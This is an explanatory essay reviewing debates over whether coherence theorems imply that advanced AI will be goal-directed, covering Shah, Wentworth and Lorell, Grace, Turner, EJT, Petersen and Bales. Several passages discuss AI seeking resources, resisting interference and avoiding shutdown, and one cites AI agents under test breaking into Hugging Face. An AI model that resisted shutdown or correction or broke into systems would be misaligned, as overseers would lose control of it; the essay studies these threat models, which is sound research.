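Suppose a robot is in a flat with a kitchen, a bedroom and a hall. Each minute it can stay where it is or move to any other room, and utility depends only on which room it is in at noon. Its policy is always to stay put. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there, although it could have gone to the bedroom. So if the policy is optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the bedroom. If it starts in the bedroom, it stays there too, so the bedroom must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to the hall, so the policy is optimal only if all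 three rooms have equal value.

A robot that twitches without leaving the room follows this policy as far as its location is concerned. Shah's utility function over histories makes it a perfect maximiser. If utility depends only on the final room, the robot's behaviour is optimal only when all rooms have equal value. But a robot that heads for the kitchen from wherever it starts is optimal if the kitchen is worth 1 and the other rooms 0.

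The theorem generalises this. We can work backwards from noon and give each room at each earlier time the value of the best final room the robot could still reach from it:

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Suppose the policy moves from one state to A when it could have moved to B, and from another state, at the same time step, to B when it could have moved to A. The first move requires A to be at least as valuable as B, and the second requires the reverse, so A and B must be equally valuable. The final states the agent reaches from A and from B must therefore be equally valuable too.

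Each inconsistency of this kind requires two final states to have equal value, and these equalities can link up. If X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, all three are equal. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the equalities link every final state, only uniform values make the policy optimal, and that otherwise some non-uniform values also make it optimal.

So the theorem rules out fewer policies than one might expect. Suppose the robot stays put if it starts in the kitchen or the bedroom, but goes to the kitchen if it starts in the hall. It treats the kitchen and the bedroom inconsistently, but its policy is optimal if we give each of them a value of 1 and the hall a value of 0. The theorem rules out a policy only when its inconsistencies connect every state to every other state.

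Wentworth and Lorell use the result to answer the complaint that any system maximises some utility function. They write that the complaint usually reflects ignorance, because coherence concerns utility "over some specific stuff". In a footnote they exempt Shah, who by their account knew that the complaint was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point. They also say that their restriction is essential. If we allow rewards at earlier times, we can reward the agent for whatever it does and make those rewards large enough to outweigh the final value. Every policy is then optimal for some utility function, as in Shah's construction.

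The theorem shows that "this system maximises a utility function" can have real content if someone specifies in advance what the utility is about. But this makes step 2 of the argument harder to defend. An AI might never do worse than it could have done by its own standards and still fail Wentworth and Lorell's test, if those standards don't concern final states. Anyone who uses the theorem to predict what AI will do therefore has to argue separately that AI will care about how things turn out. One commenter on the theorem made the related complaint that coherence theorems usually derive a utility function from preferences, whereas this one starts with values on outcomes and so skips the hard part.

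Another commenter identified a case in which the result rules out no behaviour. If the agent always starts in the same place and no state can be reached by more than one route, each path leads to its own final state. Whatever path the agent takes, we can say that it wanted to end up there. The real world may be closer to this case than the flat is, because events usually leave traces.

There are also limits that Wentworth and Lorell state themselves. The setting has no uncertainty, and although it is easy to let actions have chancy results, the proof collapses if the agent is unsure which state it is in. On the other hand, the result survives small errors. If a policy is only nearly optimal, an inconsistency between A and B shows that their values are close instead of equal. The proof also needs no traders or money pumps, so the reply that nobody will bother to exploit an AI does not touch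 it. (An agent unable to rank the rooms might also stay put, and this possibility belongs to EJT's separate objection about completeness.)

In a comment on a later discussion, Shah agreed that maximising expected utility has content once we know how a system would act in situations it hasn't met. He kept his main conclusion but made it more precise, saying that coherence arguments don't imply danger from AI unless we add assumptions about the structure of the world or about which utility functions are possible. He said he might retitle his post to reflect this.

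### Changing the odds

The title used to say that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behaviour. One commenter suggested "entail" instead, because in ordinary speech "imply" can mean "make more likely".

Grace relied on this difference in her reply, a 2021 post. She granted that some utility function fits any behaviour, but argued that coherence is still relevant to prediction. Wet pavements could be due to a burst pipe, but they still make it more likely that it has rained. Similarly, coherence could make some kinds of behaviour more common without ruling any out.

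Any agent can be described as coherent, but Grace argued that this doesn't make every agent coherent, so coherence can still change the odds. An agent's behaviour comes from something inside it, and coherence is a relation between that behaviour and the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. An observer can invent preferences that fit the twitching robot's behaviour, but if its actual preferences are different and conflict, it still has a reason to change.

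She illustrates this with two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars look the same from outside, but we should expect the second couple to drive off eventually.

In her AI example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant likes agreeing to things, or likes gym bills with certain prime factors, its choices are flawless. But if it prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, it is giving away money for nothing and would do better by its own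 preferences to stop.

Under this pressure, an AI might revise itself, its designers might correct it, or more coherent competitors might displace it. Grace then argues that correction will tend to produce agents that look more goal-directed. An agent that has been trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve, and is much less likely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. A fixed rate also wastes less, and an agent that wastes less makes more progress in one direction, just as a company would get more done if it stopped replacing its chief executive every few months.

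Grace calls these hypotheses plausible but acknowledges that they leave much open. Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet they still give the inconsistent answers that Allais predicted. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no internal pressure to change, because its preferences are consistent. Grace also sets aside whether an agent that is actually incoherent should want to reform by its own standards.

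A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists conditions that something like this process would need. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be difficult if it is spread across many preferences. The risk of loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The possibility of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. The page concludes that there is pressure to become coherent, but that "for all we know" it may often be too weak to matter.

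The weakest point in Grace's case is the idea of an inner preference. She suggests in a footnote that something might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is very close to what people mean by goal-directedness. One critic also objected that this definition again relies on behaviour, which is where Shah's argument started. AI Impacts accepts part of the point and says that the pressure operates "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". Grace's argument may therefore explain how an agent's weak and muddled goals become strong and consistent, but it gives no reason to expect the muddled goals in the first place.

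### Simple utility functions

Another way to restore content is to allow any utility function but favour simple ones. Ronny Fernandez developed this idea in a 2019 response to Shah. Suppose you want a short computer program that predicts the twitching robot. One program could print "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement that scores best on a utility function rewarding whatever the robot actually brings about. The second program is much longer and predicts no better.

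For a chess program, by contrast, asking what move would help it win gives good predictions quickly, while tracing its code by hand would take far too long. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility, where "best" can mean needing the least computation or having the shortest description. On this view Shah's function fails because we can't use it to predict anything until we have seen what the robot does. Fernandez compared it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch.

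Shah replied that the proposal depends as much on the observer as on the machine. Many people with no technical training can best predict what their laptop will do by imagining that it is trying to do something, and they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez answered that his definition was also meant to cover mice, which have goals and are harmless. He thought the danger grows with the power of the optimiser that the best model describes. Another commenter objected that to find out whether treating an AI as a maximiser gives the best predictions, we have to compare those predictions with what the AI does. If we can already work out what it does, we could simply check whether it will deceive us.

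The commenter who found the gap in Shah's scoring rule defended simplicity on physical grounds. A truly arbitrary policy needs a table with a separate entry for every history. If an agent makes just 300 observations, each with two possible results, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can build the table, and any real machine must use a shorter rule. But Shah pointed out that a robot that just twitches is easy to build. Physical limits rule out most policies, but many of the remaining ones have nothing to do with goals.

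Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, considered typical reward functions instead of simple ones. He proved results about reward functions drawn at random, and in the discussion under Shah's post he described them as showing that most such functions favour keeping options open. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a final state in which the agent is switched off, and the second gives it a choice of three other final states. If we draw the values of the four states independently from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best. The best state is therefore behind the second door three times out of four, so an agent that maximises its reward will usually avoid being switched off.

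The calculation depends on attaching value to final states. If we instead attach random values to whole sequences of actions, and each door leads to equally many sequences, neither door has an advantage. Turner shared the intuition that random utilities over histories might not lead agents to seek power. So his results need assumptions about what the agent values and how its values are distributed, and coherence supplies neither. He acknowledged the possible objection that designers don't draw rewards from his distribution, but thought it mattered little.

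### Training as the missing premise

In 2026 a critic reopened the argument with a long comment under Shah's post, asking whether the objection was as bad as it looked. Returning to the fruit trader, the critic argued that if a developer trains an AI by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores, and scores it on later outcomes, then strategies that keep returning to where they started will score badly and training will weaken them. Evolution has likewise left most animals with something like a ranked list of desires. One could reply that an AI might prefer histories full of circular trades, but in the critic's view this would miss the point, because training would remove that preference too. As a practical example, the critic cited the July 2026 incident in which AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

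Another commenter answered that the argument needs two parts. The first is a reason to think that outcomes matter to the AI. The second is the claim that if they do, and the AI is highly competent, it will seek resources and resist interference. Shah's point was that the first part is necessary. Developers do train AI on outcomes, which is a good reason to accept the first part, but that reason comes from how AI is trained and not from any coherence theorem.

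This commenter strongly expects by default that powerful future AIs will care almost exclusively about outcomes, but still values the distinction because, without an airtight proof, there may be room to design an AI that also cares about other things. A third participant accepted the body of Shah's post but thought its title false and harmful, arguing that developers now train AIs roughly to maximise reward and that this is enough to predict goal-directed behaviour. The second commenter defended the title, arguing that the usual arguments define doing better by the agent's own preferences, and that an agent that doesn't want to affect the future can satisfy those preferences perfectly.

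The critic's argument is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, and probably a better one than the theorem. But making it means giving up the claim that coherence is enough. The argument's strength also depends on details of training that the theorem doesn't cover. A developer can score how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself, and training then rewards certain histories. Scores only affect behaviour that occurs during training, so a circular preference that doesn't lower the system's score may survive. And a system trained to finish tasks within an hour need not care what happens the following week, although it may well pursue the task forcefully during that hour.

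### What consistent choices would show about a trained model

These replies also affect how one could test a real system for coherence. A researcher could ask a language model to choose between pairs of outcomes and check whether one utility function fits all its answers. This test is useful as long as the researcher fixes the list of outcomes beforehand and treats each as the same outcome whenever it appears. Otherwise, a utility function over histories could fit any set of answers.

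With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs. If the model must choose one outcome from each pair, there are 2⁴⁵ possible sets of answers, or about 35 trillion. Only 3,628,800 of them agree with some ranking of the ten outcomes. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a consistent set about once in ten million attempts, so consistent answers would be a discovery about the model. Shah similarly described the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as useful because it lets someone replace an enormous table of choices with one number for each outcome.

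But a model could pass the test perfectly by always choosing the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically, much like Shah's agent that prefers actions beginning with "A". Its answers would be complete and transitive, and a utility function that follows alphabetical order would fit all of them. A researcher could expose this rule by rewording the outcomes. Even if the answers stayed the same after rewording, the model might do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

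To learn about goals, the researcher would have to let the system act. She could name a final state in advance, start the system from several different positions, block its usual route and see whether it finds another way there. This is roughly what distinguishes the robot heading for the kitchen from the robot that stays put. The result would be direct evidence about whether the system is goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

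A poor score on the pairwise questions would not rule out goals either. A system might pursue one task very persistently and answer almost at random about hypothetical outcomes unrelated to that task. Its preferences would fail completeness or transitivity over the full list of outcomes, but it could still resist anyone who tried to stop it from finishing the task.

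## Why incomplete preferences need not be exploitable

Shah's objection did not address step 1, the claim that agents that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. In 2023 EJT argued that no theorem establishes this claim. In a reply to a commenter, he called it provably false, because an agent that has incomplete preferences can still avoid dominated strategies by following one simple rule.

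### The theorems cited for step 1

EJT goes through six results that people have called coherence theorems, three of which are representation theorems. The VNM theorem takes probabilities as given, whereas Savage's theorem uses different axioms and derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem is a similar result for preferences over propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow". None of the three involves trades, losses or dominated strategies, so we can't learn from them what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom.

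Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they are about beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. She will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for another worth £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she is certain to lose 20p. A bookmaker can do this to anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, and a related argument applies to people who update their beliefs in the wrong way. Cox's theorem, which doesn't involve losses, is also about beliefs, and shows that those meeting certain conditions have the same structure as probabilities. An agent could have flawless probabilities and still be unable to rank two outcomes, in which case it has no utility function.

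The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky called the "real argument" for expected utility, comes closest to what step 1 needs. Suppose a doctor is choosing between three policies for a disease and scores the results from 0 to 10. Treating everyone scores 8 if the patient is ill and 4 if the patient is well. Treating nobody scores 2 and 10. Treating only patients who test positive scores 7 and 9. No policy dominates another, and each is best for some probability of illness: treating everyone above 5/6, treating nobody below 1/6, and relying on the test in between. According to the theorem, a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a probability above zero.

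This result connects dominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes the scores are given. To give one result an 8 and another a 7, the doctor must already be able to rank them. If she cannot say whether an extra year of life is worth a serious side effect, she has no scores and the theorem does not apply to her. EJT points out that the proof treats each policy's scores as a point in space and finds the probabilities by separating the available points from the better ones. Without completeness, the policies have no scores and so cannot be represented as points.

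### Gaps and ties

If none of these theorems establishes completeness, a defender of step 1 needs another argument for it. Economists who equate preference with choice would say that no argument is needed, because an agent that sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other is indifferent between them.

EJT answers that there are two ways to lack a preference. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to one pot, the agent will prefer that pot. This agent was indifferent between the original pots, meaning that it found each at least as good as the other. Now suppose the agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. It might have no preference here either, and it might still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. In that case the agent has a preferential gap, meaning that it finds neither option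 at least as good as the other. This violates completeness.

An observer who sees just one choice cannot tell a preferential gap from indifference, because the agent may choose arbitrarily in both cases. But she can tell them apart by varying the options. If the agent sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, still does so when the egg comes with a dollar, and always takes the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, then no single scale of value fits its choices. The album would have to be exactly as good as the egg alone and exactly as good as the egg with a dollar, which the agent prefers to the egg alone. With people, a large enough bonus usually settles the choice, though EJT says a gap need not have this feature.

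### The egg and the album

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against agents with preferential gaps. It involves an egg (A), an album (B), and the egg minus one dollar (A-minus). The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with the egg and knows that a trader will make two offers.

```
First choice
├── keep the egg ............................ A
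└── swap the egg for the album
    └── Second choice
        ├── keep the album .................. B
        └── give the album and $1
            to get the egg back ............. A-minus
```

The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it might accept the first swap. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it might accept the second too. It then has the egg and one dollar less than if it had refused both swaps, so its strategy is dominated.

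However, the agent's preferences do not force it to accept both swaps. An agent with circular tastes in fruit ends up with a loss because it prefers each trade to refusing, whereas this agent could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. EJT proposes a rule that ensures it refuses at least one, which is that the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent will not pay a dollar to get it back, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg. It keeps the album, which it does not consider worse than the egg minus a dollar.

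EJT argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will receive, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent has passed up some option X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it excludes Y while the agent prefers Y to Z. It excludes Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. But if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z, so both remaining options are worse than X. An agent that foresaw this would have taken X when it was available.

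An agent that doesn't know what choices it will face may still lose out, but in EJT's view we should then blame its ignorance and not its preferences. Complete preferences would not prevent such losses either. An agent with complete preferences might turn down $10 because it expects to choose between $9 and $11 later, and then find that the real choice is between $9 and $8.

A commenter found that the original rule fails when chance is involved. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a 90% chance of $200 and wins nothing, and someone then offers it $49. The rule forbids taking the $49 because it is worse than the $50 the agent turned down. Strictly speaking, the rule also forbids keeping nothing, so the agent cannot obey it at all. EJT agreed and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down. The agent can now take the $49, and it ends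 up with less than it could have had only because it was unlucky.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he could easily supply the missing argument. If an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent, having no preference either way, would presumably not object. He said that this argument, combined with the complete class theorem, gave at least one coherence theorem.

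The argument that incomplete preferences are exploitable is weakest where it assumes that an agent with no preference between two options will not object to a swap. An agent following EJT's rule accepts the swap of the egg for the album but objects to the second swap. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete case of something powerful that steers the future, cannot be viewed as a maximiser and is not dominated. He added that it would prove nothing to show that the theorem does not apply to a rock, which has no preferences. EJT replied that a rock is the wrong comparison, because we can describe it as indifferent between all options and therefore as having complete preferences. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with a gap in its preferences between A and B. This example meets the logical demand but gives little idea of what such a machine would be like.

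Another commenter argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so if a utility function fits an agent's behaviour, it does not matter whether the agent produced that behaviour by remembering options it had turned down. EJT replied that this depends on what the preferences are about. If they are about whole sequences of trades, some utility function will fit the agent's behaviour, as Shah showed, but the argument then yields no predictions. If they are about eggs and albums, an outside observer can see both the gap in the agent's preferences and its rule about options it has turned down.

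EJT's reply on transitivity was less secure. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry, but has a gap between the apple and the cherry. Its preferences are not transitive, though they don't form a cycle. One commenter proposed letting it choose between the apple and the cherry, then charging it a penny to swap the cherry for a banana and another to swap the banana for an apple. EJT replied that an agent that foresaw these offers would take the apple at once, because taking the cherry would leave it with an apple minus two pence. The commenter then pointed out that the agent would even pay a penny for the apple at the start, in effect paying to avoid having more options. EJT was inclined to call this irrational, though it was not a dominated strategy. He also said he had become less convinced that we can assume an advanced AI would know its offers in advance, so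 there may be reason to expect its preferences to be transitive.

### Gustafsson and the options that are gone

Gustafsson (2022), whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses Chang's tree, also built a version that does force the agent to lose. He argues that paying a dollar for the egg at the second choice cannot be irrational, because the agent does not prefer the album and the earlier chance to keep the egg is gone. This relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Yet accepting both swaps is clearly irrational, and he holds that any irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the mistake must be the first swap. He concludes that an agent is rationally required to keep the egg instead of moving to a point where it might end up with the egg minus a dollar. He uses this requirement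 to build a tree in which every step toward the loss is compulsory.

One commenter thought this requirement treats options the agent cannot compare as if they were equal in value. If a banana and an apple were exactly equal in value, even a tiny risk of ending up with a slightly worse banana would be a reason to avoid a choice. But if the agent cannot compare bananas and apples, that tiny risk does not settle which choice is better. The agent can also avoid ending up with the worse banana by not choosing it when the time comes.

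EJT's reply is more general. Separability may be a requirement of rationality, but it supports a prediction about AI only if advanced AIs will in fact make each choice the same way whatever options they had earlier. Any system that takes into account the options it has turned down is a counterexample. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the same assumption. Gustafsson replaces short-sighted agents with ones that plan ahead, but these agents still ignore the past.

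EJT's rule also differs from resolute choice, the policy of making a plan and keeping to it whatever happens. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in a separate chapter. That policy can require an agent to choose something it likes less at the time. EJT's rule never requires this if EJT's three assumptions hold, but the agent does have to remember what it has refused. A commenter suggested that the memory might be more useful for something else, and that the rule might fail against a clever opponent, because an agent can't always refuse a bad outcome, as when a wolf attacks a sheep.

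EJT points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent already has complete preferences. If completeness fails, those arguments do not establish these three axioms either.

### Contracts between subagents

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can be thought of as a committee whose members each have a utility function. The committee makes a trade only if no member objects, so nobody can use a series of trades to drain its money. But EJT noticed that this policy can miss a free gain. Suppose the agent has an egg and can swap it for an album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. The member who prefers the egg to the album vetoes the first swap, so the committee never gets the dollar.

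In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell develop a counterargument they credit to Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI. They say the committee's members will make contracts with each other that complete the committee's preferences. Suppose the committee is a couple, Iris and Theo, who must agree on every purchase. Next month someone will offer them either a piano or a boat, with equal probability. The piano would be worth 3 to Iris and −1 to Theo, and the boat would be worth 3 to Theo and −1 to Iris. If each keeps a veto, they will refuse either offer and gain nothing. If they agree now to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. They will therefore sign the agreement and then act like one agent that adds their utilities together.

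Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members will keep improving the contract as long as such gains remain. If they can make any contract they like, they will end up without serious gaps in their combined preferences, and will only have to bargain over how much weight each member gets. This is a better argument for complete preferences than the money pump because it doesn't require a trader to exploit the agent. It also implies that an agent that starts with gaps has a reason to remove them.

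The argument is strongest against an agent that gives each member a permanent veto, but an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to grant one. It could compare whole plans instead of single purchases. Refusing both offers is worse for both Iris and Theo than being willing to accept either, so the agent would discard that plan. Accepting only the piano gives Iris an expected gain of 1.5 and Theo an expected loss of 0.5, so it is neither better nor worse than being willing to accept either offer. The agent can therefore avoid the waste and still leave some plans unranked.

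### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen developed this idea formally. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In Chang's tree, an opportunistic agent never ends up with the egg minus a dollar. In the committee's case, it never ends up with the plain egg, which is worse than the egg plus a dollar, though it may still stop at the album. EJT's rule as worded does not exclude the plain egg there, because it applies only to options the agent has already turned down.

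Under Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent looks at every plan still open to it at each point and discards any that it considers worse than another. Among the rest, it chooses any plan that was not already worse than another when it chose earlier. The rule only breaks ties or gaps between acceptable plans, so it never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Petersen proved that an agent following it is opportunistic when it knows the whole decision tree, even if chance decides some branches. If the agent makes a new plan at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards from the end does not need this restriction. The preferences do not have to be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle with a strict preference.

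These theorems about the rule show that preference gaps alone don't make an agent choose dominated plans. They don't settle whether an agent that follows the rule for long enough will start to act as if it had no gaps, a worry Petersen calls trammelling. In the version EJT had conceded, an agent following his rule must act as if its preferences were complete once it has made a wide enough variety of choices, although that might take a very long time or never happen.

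Petersen argues that when an agent knows the structure of its choices, predictable behaviour is not evidence that it has lost a gap in its preferences. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have gone to the water. A critic in the comments replied that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then behaves as though it had complete preferences. Some proposals for making AI accept shutdown need the gap to affect what the agent does later, so it doesn't help them that the agent might have chosen a different plan at the beginning.

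Petersen formally analyzes what happens when the agent discovers choices it had not thought of. If the new choices involve only outcomes that were already available, the gaps in its preferences do not close. If they bring in new outcomes, some gaps may close, but others can remain. Suppose the outcomes fall into two groups, eggs with various amounts of money and albums with various amounts of money, and the agent can rank outcomes within each group but not across them. However many choices it faces, its choice between the best egg outcome and the best album outcome will remain arbitrary. This proof assumes that outcomes divide into such groups, and Petersen did not extend his analysis to cases that combine undiscovered choices with chance.

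### What the word "theorem" covers

Part of the argument over EJT's post is about its title, *There are no coherence theorems*. One commenter objected that a theorem is still a theorem if you reject its assumptions, and compared the title to "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. It doesn't apply to approval voting, which doesn't use rankings, but nobody would say that the theorem therefore doesn't exist.

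That is correct, and EJT accepts that the VNM theorem and the others are real theorems. The title is true on his definition and false on the commenter's, but the choice of definition doesn't affect any conclusion about AI. Another commenter added that if someone claimed Arrow's theorem revealed a "deep core of electoral process" that would spoil every important election, it would be reasonable to ask whether the theorem's assumptions covered the system in question. Step 1 makes a similarly general claim, so it matters whether the assumptions of the theorem it relies on hold for AI.

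The commenter who raised Arrow's theorem also objected that completeness seemed reasonable, and he asked for a realistic case of a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it. Others suggested that ranking everything might take too many resources, or that a system might learn its values from people, whose own preferences have gaps, or do nothing in situations unlike any in its training. These are sketches rather than working systems, but they describe ordinary engineering choices. A further reply was that an agent with one trivial gap in its preferences is almost identical to a maximiser, and that maximisers may be the simplest powerful agents to build. EJT agreed that this could well be right about what people will build, but added that agents can have any number of gaps without pursuing dominated strategies, and that an agent with many gaps may behave very differently from a maximiser.

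### Whether developers will remove exploitable preferences

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales examines step 2, the prediction that advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. He also doubts step 1, because the argument for the continuity axiom never ends in a guaranteed loss. But he suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model an AI's behaviour from outside.

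An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of it. The agent gets something for its penny each time, though its behavior looks strange. Bales calls such an agent quasi-exploitable. An AI that cared about suffering, and treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, might behave this way, and he sees no clear reason why its designers would have to correct it.

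The usual argument for step 2 is that exploitable preferences should disappear because people will put enormous effort into making AI competent, competition will eliminate weaker systems, and AI will help improve its successors. Bales accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it would remove all such preferences. As Harris explains in a summary of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, companies face fierce competition but are exploitable in the technical sense, because their boards often decide by majority vote. Suppose one director ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each director is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Firms keep voting, presumably because the losses are small or the benefits of voting are larger.

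The benefits of making an AI's preferences consistent may be small for similar reasons. An AI gains nothing by protecting itself from trades that nobody will offer. Consistent preferences also don't protect it from most of what people call exploitation, such as fraud, threats or a rival who knows more about the stock market. A developer who wants to protect an AI from bad investments would do better to teach it finance than to check whether its preferences satisfy the axioms.

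Making an AI's preferences consistent can have large drawbacks. Choosing as if maximising expected utility across finely described situations is computationally intractable, so a real system can at best approximate it. An AI that helps to design its successor may also not want to remove its own inconsistencies. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences would have to lack at least one of these preferences, and might spend money to get A instead of C. The original AI would see this as paying for a worse result.

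These arguments are about what developers and AI systems have reason to do. They don't conflict with Gustafsson's claim that rationality requires complete preferences, because a requirement of rationality can be too demanding to be worth meeting. Bales expects the pressure to make AI systems resemble expected-utility maximisers more closely than they otherwise would, mainly in situations that they often face and in which someone is likely to try to exploit them. An AI that trades shares all day might price them very consistently and still have no ranking of outcomes outside its work.

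## The case that the formalism invited overconfidence

The claim that expected-utility theory caused overconfidence about AI could mean three things. The theory could have led people to believe that advanced AI will pursue goals in dangerous ways when they otherwise would not have. It could have made people more confident in a belief they already held for other reasons. Or it could have hidden an assumption that people would have questioned if it had been stated in plain English.

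If the theory supplied the belief, people who never relied on the theorems should rarely have reached it, and people who lost faith in the theorems should have dropped it. If the theory raised confidence, some people should have become more certain when they learned the theorems, or less certain when critics explained their limits. The best test would be to survey readers before and after they encountered the theorems or the criticism. Without such a survey, we have to rely on what people wrote. It is easier to show that the theory hid an assumption, because that takes only an argument written in terms of utility and a restatement that makes the missing premise obvious.

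### One word for a description and a motive

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean the tendency to produce happiness. In the VNM theorem, utility is a number that summarises an agent's preferences. In some computer programs, it is a stored quantity that the program acts to increase.

A commenter under a 2012 post about AI blamed much confusion on two of these senses. Economists use utility to predict people, not very accurately, whereas some AI programs contain a function that takes in a description of the world and returns a score. The commenter argued that a capable program maximising such a function might tamper with its inputs, as a student might raise her grades by altering the school's records. The commenter also thought nobody knew how to build a machine that maximised utility in the economists' sense. So a result about one kind of utility does not necessarily apply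 to the other.

In another online exchange, someone wrote that according to the VNM theorem "our AGI has to have a utility function" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), even if its designers never think about utility and create one by accident. A second person objected that the function merely exists among all possible mathematical functions, and that the AI need not know it or be able to calculate it. The first replied that this was what they had meant. A reader who saw only the original sentence could not have known that it suggested more than its writer believed.

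In the slides for Yudkowsky's 2016 talk *AI Alignment*, "Coherent decisions imply a utility function" comes directly before an example in which a programmer gives a robot a utility function for filling a cauldron. Omohundro similarly went from a theorem about behaviour to the claim that a rational agent represents its utilities separately from its probabilities.

Alex Turner, who proved the results about random reward functions, has complained more generally about suggestive names. His list of misleading terms includes "utility", "reward", "agent" and "optimal". "Reward", for example, sounds like something the system wants, but it may only be a signal that the training process uses to adjust the system. Turner builds on an old criticism of programmers who call the main loop of a program "understand". According to that criticism, they should call it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince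 anyone that it understands anything.

We can do the same with the argument about AI by calling the VNM function a G-score. Steps 1 to 3 still work. An agent without a G-score may pursue dominated strategies, advanced AI will not pursue them, and so advanced AI will have a G-score. Step 4 then concludes that the agent will resist shutdown to protect its G-score. But a G-score summarises what an agent prefers, so this doesn't follow unless we already know that the agent prefers to stay on. The word "utility" makes that extra premise easy to miss.

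Yudkowsky did warn readers about this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He wrote that "Utility isn't a solid thing" and that he had not proved there was some separate thing called utility to pursue. He also apologised for the confusing resemblance between the words "utility" and "utilitarianism". Turner credits him with an earlier essay against suggestive names in AI. The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had given a similar warning in 1957, when they listed common fallacies about utility. One was the idea that someone prefers an option *because* it has a higher utility, when in fact the option is assigned a higher utility because the person prefers it.

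If the word "utility" misled people, it did so despite explicit warnings. Readers also disagreed about how much harm such words do. One thought "utility" was among the most harmful, while another defended a writer criticized for relying on the word "reward", because she had explained what she meant by it.

### A stand-in for goal-directedness

Ngo made a broader diagnosis in a 2021 reply to Grace. He thought that people worry about AI being goal-directed but have only an intuitive idea of what that means, and that expected-utility maximisation had been used in place of a theory. Shah had shown that a purely behavioural definition fits any agent. Ngo argued that the main thing missing after that was an account of what it would mean for a real machine to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser, rather than a better argument that AI will become coherent.

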